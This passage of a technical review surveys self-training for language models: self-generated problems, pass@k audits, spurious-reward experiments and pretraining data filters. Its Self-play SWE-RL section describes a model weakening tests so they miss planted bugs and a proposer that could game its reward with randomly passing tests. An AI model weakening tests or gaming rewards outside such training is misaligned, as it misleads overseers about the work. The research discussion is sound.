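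It is less clear how far such renewal can go. The four-billion-parameter model that Li and colleagues trained averaged 42.5% on six benchmarks with TTRL-CoCoV, compared with 32.7% with TTRL and 45.6% with true answers. An eight-billion-parameter model fell further short of its counterpart trained on true answers, by 6.2 points. After further training without the bonus for unusual lengths, the smaller model beat the one trained on true answers by an average of 2.5 points on the three benchmarks reported. All these results come from mathematics and science questions with short final answers, where a program can count votes and the majority is right often enough for a verifier to learn from it.

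DeepSeekMath-V2 falls between the two groups. Its graders first learned to judge proofs from human grades, and the last two rounds of training then used the model's own readings. Any improvement in the graders from those last rounds came from computation and from standards that mathematicians had already supplied. Extra readings can help the graders reliably catch what they would otherwise catch only occasionally, but cannot supply a standard they never learned. The system would again need a mathematician or a formal proof checker to find errors that every reading misses.

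## Training experiments in which the model writes its own problems

The loops described so far draw on a fixed collection of problems. After several rounds, a model may solve most of them every time and fail the rest every time, which leaves no problems with both correct and incorrect answers for the verifier to choose between. Gains can therefore stop even if the verifier is no worse than before. In the earlier one-round example, the same verifier added 6 percentage points when the model started at 90% accuracy, but 24 when it started at 40%.

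New and harder problems could thus reopen the gap, as long as the verifier judges answers to them about as accurately as it judged answers to the old ones. Whether it stays that accurate depends largely on the source of its judgments.

### One step harder each round

Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, trained models with only 14 million parameters from scratch on arithmetic, copying and mazes. In one task, the model added numbers written with the last digit first, which makes carrying easier. It was first trained on two million correct sums of up to 16 digits. In each round, a program generated 50,000 addition problems one digit longer than before, the model answered each once, and its answers were added to the training data as if they were correct.

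| Task | Longest problems with correct answers supplied | Filter on the model's answers | Length reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Addition, last digit first | 16 digits | None | 100 digits |
| Copying a string | 10 characters | None | Over 120 characters |
| Ordinary addition | 10 digits | Length | About 75 digits |
| Multiplication | 5 by 5 digits | Length and agreement | 10 by 10 digits |
| Shortest path through a maze | 9 steps | Agreement | 30 steps |

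The last three tasks needed a filter. Wrong answers to the longer arithmetic problems were often too short because the model had dropped digits or steps, so a length filter removed answers much shorter than the longest in their batch. An agreement filter kept an answer only if most of several separately trained models gave it. Requiring four out of five to agree raised the accuracy of the answers to 5-by-6-digit multiplications from 31% to 93%. On mazes, agreement worked about as well as a program that checked every path.

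Without a filter, training on these tasks led to what Lee and colleagues call an error avalanche, where mistakes at one length cause more mistakes at the next. To see how many errors the loop could tolerate, they planted wrong answers in the training data for last-digit-first addition. The model tolerated them up to a threshold, which was higher after 20 rounds than after five. Random numbers did less harm than nearly correct answers with a digit dropped or off by one. The model memorised its old mistakes but seems to have treated them as exceptions to a rule that most of the data still followed.

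The runs without a filter are hard to reconcile with the strong form of the thesis. The model gave one answer to each problem and trained on every answer, so there was no selection and the generation–verification gap was zero by definition. It still progressed from 16-digit sums to 100-digit ones. A model that has mastered sums of one length can nearly always do slightly longer ones, and training on those lets it do longer ones still. The model therefore improved by generalising, without judging its own answers. The limit on information still holds, because the rule for addition was already implicit in the two million correct sums.

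The method depends on having one rule that works for problems of every length and a program that can supply problems exactly one step harder. Lee and colleagues note that difficulty is much harder to define in ordinary mathematics or language, and that their models wrote only the answers, not the problems.

### Problems checked by running code

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, had one language model write the problems as well as solve them. Every task involves a short Python program, its input and its output, and the solver has to supply one of the three:

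- the output, given the program and the input;
- an input that leads to a given output;
- a program that fits a set of inputs and outputs, given half of them and a short description.

For the first two kinds, the model, acting as proposer, writes a program and an input. Running the program produces the answer, so the model doesn't have to supply it. Automatic checks discard programs that crash, use forbidden packages or give different outputs on two runs. Python also checks the solver's answers.

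The proposer's reward depends on the share s of the solver's attempts that succeed. It is zero if s is 0 or 1, and 1 − s otherwise, so the best task is one that the solver rarely but sometimes gets right. If the solver's true chance of success is p and it makes n attempts, the proposer's average reward is

1 − p − (1 − p)ⁿ.

With eight attempts at a task, the expected reward is highest when each attempt has about a 26% chance of success. A task with a 1% chance of success per attempt earns almost nothing, because all eight attempts usually fail.

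The trained models improved on standard tests of programming and mathematics, although they had practised on neither kind of test problem:

| Starting model | Programming | Mathematics | Gain in overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 28.5% → 31.6% | 3.4% → 6.8% | 3.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 51.2% → 54.9% | 18.8% → 26.5% | 5.7 points |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 56.6% → 61.6% | 23.9% → 39.1% | 10.2 points |
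| Qwen2.5-Coder-14B | 60.0% → 63.6% | 20.2% → 43.0% | 13.2 points |

On tests resembling the training tasks, the 3B model levelled off, while the 7B and 14B models kept improving past 200 training steps. Ordinary instruction training may be able to produce some of the same gain. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B's average score rose from 39.8% to 46.8%, and Alibaba's instruction-trained version scores 46.7%.

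Rewarding the proposer for well-chosen difficulty helped less than one might expect. When Zhao, Wu and colleagues trained only the solver, Qwen2.5-7B still averaged 45.4%. Showing the proposer some of its earlier tasks and asking for something different mattered more. Without that step, the average was 43.8%.

### Problems checked by majority vote

Most subjects have no equivalent of a Python interpreter. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, therefore used majority votes. They started with two copies of a model, a challenger that writes mathematics questions and a solver that answers each one ten times. If s is now the share of answers that match the most common one, the challenger's reward is

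1 − 2·|s − ½|,

less a penalty for questions worded like others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. The trained challenger then writes 8,000 questions, a filter keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers agree, and the solver trains towards the majority answers.

The table shows average accuracy on seven mathematics tests. The last row gives the share of the 4B model's majority answers that were right, according to Google's Gemini.

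| Model (Qwen3) | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8% | 27.4% | 27.2% | 25.1% | 25.2% |
| 1.7B | 32.7% | 39.2% | 39.2% | 37.0% | 38.3% |
| 4B | 42.6% | 48.1% | 48.4% | 49.1% | 46.5% |
| Majority answers correct (4B) | – | 71% | 56% | 49% | 42% |

Most of the gain came in the first round. *Verifier-Backed Hard Problem Generation for Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a separate run of R-Zero, which went from 56.8% to 65.6%, 66.2% and then 65.8%, while a method that checks its problems with a verifier reached 69.0%. In a longer run of ten rounds on the 4B model, described in *Questioning the Questions*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that R-Zero's accuracy peaked at 49.1% in the third round and ended at 34.6%, nearly 12 points below the untrained model.

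Both systems look for problems that the solver gets right only some of the time. Python can check these problems as reliably as any others, because a program's output doesn't depend on whether the solver can predict it. R-Zero's majority vote, however, is least reliable on them. Its challenger is therefore rewarded most for questions that the shared verifier checks poorly, and a nonsensical question can earn that reward because the solver's answers to it also disagree.

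Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, check samples of R-Zero's questions for flaws such as contradictions and missing conditions. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% in the first round to 39.5% in the fifth. The filter on agreement was partly meant to remove bad questions, but only 28% of the questions it kept were valid. The questions also became repetitive. Three types made up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round, and the penalty for similar wording missed much of this repetition because the challenger kept rephrasing the questions.

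To test whether flawed questions hurt training, researchers trained the same model on two versions of a set of 1,273 questions. One version contained 507 invalid questions, which GPT-5.6-Sol had repaired in the other. The model scored 46.5% after training on the flawed version and 49.9% after training on the repaired one.

Wrong majority answers may therefore be only part of the problem. Huang, Yu and colleagues had already suspected this, because the 0.6B model peaked after a round in which 71% of its majority answers were right, while the 4B model still improved slightly in a round with 49%. But this comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because the 0.6B model declined in the next two rounds, when only 53% and 51% of its majority answers were right.

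Li, Huang and colleagues propose R-Quest as a remedy. It keeps the majority vote but first trains the solver to recognise invalid questions, and it uses a frozen copy of the starting model to compare questions and reject repeats. After ten rounds, accuracy was at its highest, 5.8 points above the starting model's. So a majority vote can support a longer run if something else checks the questions, but here that check initially relied on labels from a much stronger model. Absolute Zero executes code both to check problems and to determine their answers, since any program that runs and gives a repeatable output is a valid problem.

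A model trained on verdicts from code does not always score higher. In tests by Huang, Yu and colleagues, R-Zero at its best beat Absolute Zero on mathematics, by 49.9% to 46.4% with the 4B model. However, R-Zero had practised mathematics directly and Absolute Zero had not, so the comparison is weak evidence about the verdicts themselves. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison, in which a stronger model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, wrote puzzles for a 7B model to train on. The 7B model's score on a set of reasoning tasks rose by 14% in relative terms when the verdicts came from checking programs, and by 4% with answers written by Claude and no code.

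### Simulators and software bugs

Other researchers have looked for more subjects in which a computer can work out the answers. *CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) uses questions about cause and effect, such as how large a patient's tumour would have been with a different drug. Nobody can observe the true answer to such a question, but a language model can write a small simulated world as a program, and running the program answers any question about that world.

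Suppose tumour size is 10 − 3 × (drug) + u, where drug is 1 or 0 and u stands for everything else about the patient. If a patient without the drug has a tumour of size 12, u must be 2, so with the drug the size would have been 10 − 3 + 2 = 9. Real simulators have many such equations feeding into one another, and language models make mistakes when they write them all at once. Adding one variable at a time worked better. Qwen2.5-7B successfully turned a written scale for grading strokes into a program in 52 of 100 attempts this way, compared with 20 of 100 when it wrote the program in one go.

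Astorga and colleagues report that a model improved its causal reasoning by training on simulators it had written itself. They showed this for only one round of training, so the result is not evidence about repeated rounds. The training answers are also correct only for the simulated world. Most of these worlds used meaningless variable names, and practising on them can teach a model to trace consequences but not real-world facts, such as which drugs shrink tumours.

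*Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) trains a 32-billion-parameter Meta model to break and repair real programs. In one role, the model explores a code repository, works out how to run its tests, introduces a bug and weakens the tests so that they no longer catch it. Automatic checks confirm that tests that used to pass now fail, and that every changed file contributes to the bug. In the other role, the model sees what the removed tests required and must make the original tests pass. Its failed repairs become new bugs to fix.

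The model's success rate on real software issues rose by 10.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified and 7.8 on the harder SWE-Bench Pro. Throughout training, the model outperformed one trained on the same repositories with issue descriptions and tests that people had prepared. It also outperformed a model that only repaired bugs saved from earlier self-play. This second comparison supports the idea that fresh problems matter, although writing bugs may also be useful practice. As in Absolute Zero, rewarding the model for writing problems of the right difficulty made little difference.

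Wei and colleagues also explain why correct verdicts cannot guarantee useful problems. A clever enough proposer could add a test that passes at random one time in five, which would keep the difficulty close to ideal while the solver learned nothing. Banning randomness would not be enough, because the test could compute a random-looking result from the text of the solution. The proposer could also set ever longer multiplications, which stay hard forever but teach only multiplication. Unlike a chess player, who gains only by beating an opponent, a proposer can collect its full reward without the solver improving. Wei and colleagues recommend tying the problems to varied real code and not letting the proposer train for too long.

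### How much of the data is really zero

Absolute Zero and R-Zero both have "zero data" in their titles, which is true in the narrow sense that neither uses problems or answers written by people during this stage of training. All the systems still use a good deal of outside input. *SWE-growth* (2026), a newer system, openly uses more. It prepares its bug-writing model with examples built from real, resolved software issues, and has a fixed teacher model attempt the same repairs as the learner.

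| System | Who writes the problems | Where the verdicts come from | What else comes from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lee and colleagues' small models | A program, at lengths the researchers chose | Length and agreement filters, or nothing | Millions of easier problems with correct answers |
| Absolute Zero | The model | Python | A pretrained model, three task designs, safety and repeatability checks, one trivial starting program |
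| R-Zero | The model | Majority vote | A pretrained model and a prompt asking for original competition mathematics |
| R-Quest | The model | Majority vote, after a check on the question | Labels from GPT-5.6-Sol |
| CauSim | The model | Running the simulator | A pretrained model, a standard form for causal models, GPT-5 in some experiments |
| Self-play SWE-RL | The model | The repositories' tests | A pretrained model and real code with its tests |
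| SWE-growth | The model | Tests | Resolved issues, developers' fixes, a teacher model |

The largest item is the pretrained model, which was trained on a great deal of human mathematics and code. How much it learned from them seems to matter, since the same Absolute Zero procedure added 3 points to Llama-3.1-8B and 10 to Qwen2.5-Coder-7B.

Wei and colleagues call self-play with almost no outside data impressive but implausible as a route to much stronger systems. They argue that a person with only a Python interpreter could master every detail of the language but would never discover what programmers have put into real codebases, because that doesn't follow from the rules of Python. Their own system learns from real repositories, but even so they expect self-play to improve its technical skill and not its ability to communicate with people, which they think needs continued contact with human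 language.

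## Audits of whether self-training adds abilities or makes existing ones more reliable

How much these systems gain seems to depend on what the pretrained model already knew, but we can't tell from accuracy alone whether training added to that knowledge. When accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, the model may be solving problems it couldn't solve before, or it may have become more consistent on problems it used to solve occasionally. Sharpening would produce only the second kind of gain.

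### What many attempts can show

To tell new abilities from more reliable ones, researchers compare pass@k before and after training as k grows. Suppose an untrained model solves each problem in a test on 5% of its attempts. After training, it solves four fifths of the problems on 90% of its attempts and never solves the rest. Pass@1 has risen from 5% to 72%, but pass@100 has fallen from 99% to 80%. If the trained model still scores higher at large k, it has probably learned to solve new problems. If the two pass@k curves meet, training has made existing abilities more reliable, and if they cross, the model has lost the ability to solve some problems.

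Pass@k means less as k gets very large. A language model gives every possible text some probability, so with unlimited attempts any model would solve every problem. *Beyond Pass@k* (2025) points out that in this limit pass@k only counts the problems with a success rate above zero, however unreliable the model is on them. Lucky guesses also raise the score. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses would have a 64% chance of including the right one.

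### Untrained models that catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared models' performance on mathematics, programming and questions about images before and after RLVR. For mathematics, they mainly used Qwen2.5 models and Llama-3.1-8B, comparing each with a version that other researchers had trained on GSM8K and MATH with rewards for correct answers. Both versions received the same prompt, without worked examples.

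The trained versions were ahead at k = 1, but the untrained ones overtook them on every benchmark as k grew. On Minerva, a set of quantitative questions, the untrained 32B model was about nine points ahead at k = 128. In one of Yue and colleagues' own training runs, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5% while pass@256 kept falling. A model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 scored higher than its untrained version at every k. The researchers concluded that RLVR draws on reasoning the model already has, while distillation can add to it.

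They also checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to the hardest problems that each model had solved. On GSM8K, the untrained model had at least one sound solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, where the samples were tiny, the counts were five of six for the untrained model and four of six for the trained one.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* still attributes the crossing of the curves to the measure, which counts lucky guesses as successes. When it counted only answers with correct reasoning, a trained 32B Qwen model led its untrained version at every k up to 1,024. But an 8B model judged the reasoning, and across a thousand attempts a few mistaken approvals could change the result. Lucky guesses also poorly explain why the curves crossed in programming, because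 a program rarely passes a full set of tests by chance. They probably account for some of the crossing in mathematics but not all of it.

Song and colleagues found that pass@k held up when they checked solutions against the true answers. This seems to conflict with the falling curves, but they ran only a few rounds of fine-tuning, and long reinforcement learning can lose solutions in another way. Zhou (2026) explains in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* that GRPO usually gets no signal from a problem the model rarely solves. Meanwhile, training on other problems keeps changing the same network, so the rare correct solution can disappear before training reinforces it.

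To test this, Zhou identified problems that the untrained model had failed in all eight attempts. On these problems, training was set up only to keep the model close to its original behaviour. Across three runs, both pass@1 and pass@256 were higher than with ordinary GRPO. Some of the loss is therefore avoidable, even with the same verifier.

### Longer and broader training

NVIDIA researchers who developed a training recipe called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning) reached the opposite conclusion from Yue and colleagues. They argued that earlier experiments had stopped too early and concentrated on subjects, above all mathematics, in which the starting models were already well trained. ProRL starts from a 1.5B model that had already learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. It trains the model for 3,000 steps on mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and logic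 puzzles, whereas one of the programming models that Yue and colleagues tested had 832 steps. ProRL also penalises drift from a reference copy of the model, but replaces that copy from time to time, so the model can move a long way from where it began.

Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Invisible Leash*, a group that included several of ProRL's developers, then compared the trained and starting models question by question. Each model had between 1,024 and 16,384 attempts at a question, depending on the test. These are the counts for the second version of ProRL:

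| Questions | Both models solved | Only ProRL solved | Only the starting model solved | Neither solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 1,349 | 9 | 62 | 127 |
| Other subjects | 1,039 | 39 | 113 | 666 |

Overall, ProRL solved 48 questions that the starting model had not, and failed 175 that the starting model had solved. If the two models were equally good, chance would produce about as many gains as losses, so the imbalance is real. But it arises partly because there were more questions to lose than to gain. In mathematics, the starting model had solved 1,411 questions and missed only 136. ProRL gained 7% of the 136 and lost 4% of the 1,411.

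The effect of training differed between puzzles. On a hard graph-colouring task, single-attempt accuracy rose from 12% to 96%, but both models solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL led 28% to 4% with one attempt but trailed 30% to 40% with 1,024. On three other kinds of puzzle, an earlier version of ProRL kept its lead at every number of attempts tested. So prolonged training can widen the range of problems a model can solve, as ProRL's developers claimed, but it did so on a minority of tasks and narrowed the range on some others.

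*Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) suggests that whether reinforcement learning adds an ability may depend on what the model has already learned. In a controlled task, the model had to combine facts from memory with facts from the prompt. When it had learned the two component skills separately, reinforcement learning gave it a lead that persisted up to k = 512. When it had already practised the combined task, the lead disappeared as k increased.

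ProRL's progress levelled off after 3,000 steps, although its verifiers were as good as before. *BroRL* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) resumed training with 512 attempts per problem instead of 16, and performance began to rise again. If a model solves a problem in 0.5% of attempts, 8% of groups of 16 attempts contain at least one correct answer, compared with 92% of groups of 512. The plateau was thus partly due to a shortage of correct attempts to learn from, as the theory of repeated rounds with a perfect verifier would predict.

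### A benchmark of problems out of reach

On many popular tests, the starting models solve nearly every problem within a thousand attempts, so there are few left for training to add. Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) therefore built *MATH-Beyond* from problems that models fail. They started with 53,682 school-competition-level problems and removed those with answers that a program might misjudge, those that a 7B reasoning model solved within 16 attempts, and those whose listed answer neither of two stronger OpenAI models could reproduce. A suite of open models then made 1,024 attempts at each remaining problem. The final set has 181 problems that at least one model failed every time. Each starting model has its own list of failures, and any problem on that list that its trained version solves counts as an expansion of the model's abilities.

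| Trained model | Training | Problems the starting model failed | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL, first version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 7.8% |
| ProRL, second version | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 9.6% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | Reinforcement learning | 115 | 5.2% |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | Reinforcement learning | 99 | 21.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | Distillation | 112 | 58.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | Distillation | 116 | 66.4% |

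Mayilvahanan and colleagues note that the distilled models had different starting points and training, so the comparison is only illustrative. Skywork's recipe encourages varied attempts, which may explain its better result. The problems have a median difficulty of 4 out of 10, so they are not especially hard for people.

The benchmark can't detect losses, since it contains only problems the starting model failed. It can also count chance successes as expansion. If a model solves a problem once in 2,000 attempts on average, it has a 60% chance of failing all of its first 1,024 attempts, which would put the problem on its list of failures. In a second set of 1,024 attempts, the same model has a 40% chance of solving the problem, which would count as expansion even without any training.

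### What an untrained model appears to gain

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured the size of this effect. They trained Qwen3-8B for three rounds, with 256 problems per round, and had it attempt each test problem 128 times after every round. They also ran the same tests on an untrained copy of the model. The main test was the 60 problems of AIME 2025 and 2026.

The untrained copy failed all of its first 128 attempts on 25 problems. In a second set of 128 attempts per problem, it solved seven of the 25 once each, an apparent expansion of 28%. Across all ordered pairs of Xu and colleagues' eleven evaluations of the untrained model, this false expansion rate averaged 17.6% and reached 36.4%. The self-trained models scored between 16.7% and 36.4%, so the measure could not distinguish them from the untrained model.

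Requiring two correct answers removed all seven false gains, but it still left a false rate of 5.8% over all the pairs. Testing each problem once with greedy decoding was no better. On 200 MATH problems, the untrained model appeared to learn six and forget nine, mostly because the software handled many requests at once in a way that slightly changed the calculations.

Xu and colleagues therefore pooled the eleven evaluations, which gave 1,408 untrained attempts per problem, and tested whether each trained model's success rate was significantly higher. When they treated one of the untrained evaluations as if it came from a trained model, the test found no improvement in any of the eleven cases. They used it to compare four ways of training:

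- fine-tuning on solutions that agreed with a majority vote over eight samples;
- fine-tuning on solutions that matched the answer key, as in STaR;
- reinforcement learning with the majority vote as the reward;
- distillation, which used solutions from the larger model gpt-oss-120b that matched the answer key.

The table gives the number of AIME problems on which each model improved. It lists three runs for distillation and for fine-tuning on majority votes, and one for each other method.

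| Training | Change in accuracy (points) | Never solved untrained (10 problems) | Solved 1–5 times in 1,408 (12 problems) | Solved more often (38 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, fine-tuning | +3.3, −1.5, +0.7 | 0, 1, 0 | 2, 0, 0 | 17, 3, 4 |
| Answer key, fine-tuning | +1.8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Majority vote, reinforcement learning | +1.6 | 0 | 1 | 11 |
| Distillation | +13.0, +14.7, +15.8 | 3, 4, 2 | 7, 7, 6 | 26, 26, 25 |

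Distillation improved results on 8 to 11 of the 22 problems that the untrained model rarely or never solved, while self-training improved results on none to two. In a statistical model that accounted for distillation's larger overall gain, distillation still raised the odds of a correct answer almost seven times as much on these problems as on the others. Self-training showed no such extra effect.

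STaR and distillation used the same answer key to filter examples, so the filtering was equally accurate, but STaR trained the model on its own solutions and distillation trained it on a stronger model's. On problems that the model almost never solves, even perfect filtering leaves few of its own solutions to train on, and a stronger model can supply the missing correct solutions.

Self-training also made the model worse at some problems it used to solve. Xu and colleagues tested this on 1,163 MATH problems of intermediate difficulty. In one STaR run, average accuracy rose by 5.6 points, but 106 problems went from mostly right to mostly wrong. In one majority-vote run, 88 did. The median for the untrained copy was 8. More than half of these losses were larger than any change in the untrained copy's success rate. The model became less reliable on these problems, but it may still solve many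 of them occasionally.

Runs with identical settings could differ considerably. With majority voting, one run lost 0.55 problems for each one it gained, while another lost 1.53. Reinforcement learning on the AIME comparison eventually collapsed into endless repetition in all three runs. In one of them, the share of test answers that ran past the length limit rose from 47% to 96%, but a developer watching only the training signal would have thought the run was going well, because the majority vote's accuracy rose from 77.9% to 85.1%.

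The study covers one model and about 270 training steps, less than a tenth of ProRL's. Xu and colleagues trained only small adapters, sets of extra numbers added to an otherwise unchanged model. As they say, the study shows that this kind of self-training did not expand the model's abilities, not that self-training never can. The study is also inconclusive about problems entirely out of the model's reach. On the ten problems that the untrained model never solved, distillation improved results on five in at least one run and self-training on two, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

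### Gains from rewards that carry no information

An audit with proper controls can establish that a model improved, but not that the verifier was the reason. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and changed only the reward. These are the gains on MATH-500, where the model started at 49.4%:

| What earned a reward | Gain (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
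| The untrained model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Nothing (half of all responses, at random) | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The model often writes Python code in its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Before training, it did so in 65% of its answers, and those answers were much more accurate than the rest. Training raised the share to around 90% or more, even with random rewards. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised accuracy by 15 points without any training. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports a gain of 19.4 points from an irrelevant prompt. The model could therefore do much better than its starting score suggested, and almost any change in the right direction raised the score. Llama and OLMo models lack this habit or don't benefit from it, and random or wrong rewards generally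 left them no better or made them worse.

It is less clear how random rewards can push a model in a consistent direction, since on average they favour no response over another. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far one update can move a word's probability in proportion to its old value. With a limit of 20%, a word with a probability of 1% can rise only to 1.2%, but a word at 90% can never reach its limit, which would be 108%. This would favour whatever the model already tends to do. When they switched clipping off, the consistent gain disappeared.

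Other papers disagree. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that under random rewards, clipping mainly changes how varied the outputs are and carries no useful signal. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews another explanation, that the model had seen the test problems during training. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. The review also cites gains from random rewards in models outside the Qwen family and leaves the question open. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) found that the effect of random rewards on an OLMo-2 model depended on the model's stage of training and the content of the prompts.

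Accuracy rose by 21 points in these runs even though the verdicts had no relation to correctness, which, taken literally, contradicts the strong form of the thesis. But if one sentence in the prompt can produce most of the same gain, training added little that the model could not already do.

The result is a bigger problem for claims that a particular verifier caused an improvement. Rewarding correct answers raised accuracy on MATH-500 by 29 points, only about eight more than random rewards did. Much of the evidence for training on majority votes comes from the same family of models, including the main results of SRT and TTRL. When Shao and colleagues tried TTRL on ten models, it worked consistently on Qwen models but often failed on the others. A gain attributed to a verifier therefore needs a comparison run with random rewards, much like Lambert's proposed control with randomly selected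 answers, and preferably a second model family and questions newer than the model. On AIME 2025, which was newer than the model, rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed accuracy by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

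## Filtering web pages and synthetic text for pretraining

Much of what self-training brings out of a model seems to be learned in pretraining. Developers also use models to judge which web pages to pretrain the next model on. The main obstacle is cost. *FineWeb-Edu*, a popular filtered collection of web text, contains 1.3 trillion tokens, and *LittleLearner* (2026) estimates that labelling all of it with Google's Gemini Flash would cost about $46 million. At that rate, labelling the 15 trillion tokens it was selected from would cost more than $500 million.

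Developers use a large model to grade a sample of pages, then train a small classifier to predict those grades. They run this classifier, a judge trained on another model's labels, on every page and keep the pages that score above a threshold.

### FineWeb-Edu

Meta's Llama 3 and Microsoft's Phi-3 used this method on private data. Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, documented it in public. They began with 96 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and used simple rules to remove adult sites, duplicates and badly formatted pages. This left the 15 trillion tokens of FineWeb. They then built FineWeb-Edu in four steps:

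1. Grade a sample. Llama-3-70B-Instruct graded 460,000 pages from 0 to 5 for educational value.
2. Train a classifier. A small model turns each page into a list of numbers, and a linear regression predicts the grade from them. It learned from 410,000 of the grades, and the other 50,000 served as a test.
3. Score every page. This took 6,000 hours of computing on H100 chips.
4. Apply a threshold. Pages with a rounded score of 3 or more stayed, about 9% of the tokens. According to *GneissWeb* (2025), a threshold of 2 keeps 5.4 trillion tokens.

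The grading prompt uses an additive points scale, which Penedo and colleagues took from the work on self-rewarding models. A page earns one point for giving some basic information on an educational topic, even if it also contains advertisements, and a second if it addresses education in a superficial or disorganised way. The third point requires coherent text that introduces ideas from a school curriculum. A page earns the fourth if it resembles a good textbook chapter, and the fifth if it is outstanding teaching material. Llama writes a justification of up to 100 words before giving the total. The prompt focuses on primary and middle-school teaching because the researchers wanted to avoid favouring highly technical pages such as abstracts of research papers.

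On the test pages, the classifier's decisions matched Llama's with an F1 score of 82%, which counts both wrongly kept and wrongly dropped pages as errors. This score measures only agreement with Llama, and web pages have no correct labels to check against, so the real test of the filter is to train two models that differ only in their data. At 1.7 billion parameters and 350 billion training tokens, the model trained on FineWeb scored 33% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and 46% on ARC, a set of school science questions. The model trained on FineWeb-Edu scored 37% on MMLU and 57% on ARC.

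These gains are large for a change in data alone, but a filter that selects school material should help most on school exams. Penedo and colleagues chose the threshold of 3 as a compromise between performance on such exams and on other tests, such as HellaSwag, which measures common sense about everyday situations.

### A classifier without a large model's grades

*DataComp-LM* (DCLM; Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) compared filters under fixed training recipes. The best was fastText, a simple classifier that looks at words and pairs of neighbouring words. They trained it to distinguish about 200,000 examples of good text from as many random web pages, without using a language model to grade any pages. The good examples were answers to instructions from the OpenHermes 2.5 collection and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply.

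The table shows results for models with 1.4 billion parameters. Each score is an average over 22 tasks, where 0 is the level of random guessing and 100 is a perfect result.

| How pages were chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| Simple rules only | 27.5 |
| Rules, then the pages that other pages link to most | 26.1 |
| Rules, then a linear classifier on text embeddings | 27.2 |
| Rules, then asking a language model whether each page is helpful | 28.6 |
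| Rules, then the pages a small language model finds most predictable | 29.0 |
| Rules, then fastText | 30.2 |

Li and colleagues found that which examples of good text a classifier learned from mattered more than the type of classifier. Larger models trained on pages selected by fastText scored 41.0 when it had learned from the chosen examples and 35.7 when it had learned from Wikipedia articles. Keeping the top 20% of pages instead of the top 10% lowered the score from 41.0 to 38.7. They also found that human judgements of quality were of limited use for picking training data.

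A seven-billion-parameter model trained on about 280 billion tokens of DCLM's selection scored 50.8% on MMLU, compared with 37.3% for one trained on FineWeb-Edu. The two collections also differ in their source pages and cleaning, so the classifiers may not explain the whole difference. Large models influenced DCLM's filter too, because they wrote many of the examples that define good text. Those examples come from OpenHermes 2.5, which is synthetic (*Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling*, 2026).

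It seems natural to assume that such a classifier finds pages resembling its good examples. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, show that this is only half true. An ideal classifier gives page x the score

s(x) = p_good(x) / (p_good(x) + p_web(x)),

where p_good and p_web are the probabilities of the page among the good examples and on the web. The ranking depends only on their ratio. Suppose one kind of page makes up 4% of the good examples and 2% of the web, and another makes up 1% and 0.1%. The first is more typical of the good examples, but it scores 0.67 and the second scores 0.91, because the second is so unlike the ordinary web.

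In experiments by Nait Saada and colleagues, stricter filtering generally improved small models' answers to science questions. But beyond some point, it made most of the models worse at predicting the good examples themselves, sometimes worse than a model trained on unfiltered text. The researchers conclude that these classifiers work mainly by removing bad text, which requires a less capable verifier than picking the best of several good answers.

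### From one threshold to many tiers

More recent pipelines tend to sort pages into tiers and repeat the better ones. For its Nemotron-CC collection, NVIDIA combined several classifiers and grouped pages into five tiers by how well models trained on them perform (*daVinci-LLM*, 2026). Other developers can choose their own mixture of these tiers. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) uses the top tier three times and the next tier once, and leaves out the middle tier's two trillion tokens. *Olmo 3* (2025) ranks pages within each of 24 topics, so that no topic crowds out another. It drops the bottom 40% of each topic and repeats the best pages up to seven times.

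The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives unusually full figures. Reflection started with 245 billion web pages and removed exact duplicates. The table, which excludes pages in other languages, shows how many trillions of tokens then remained after each step.

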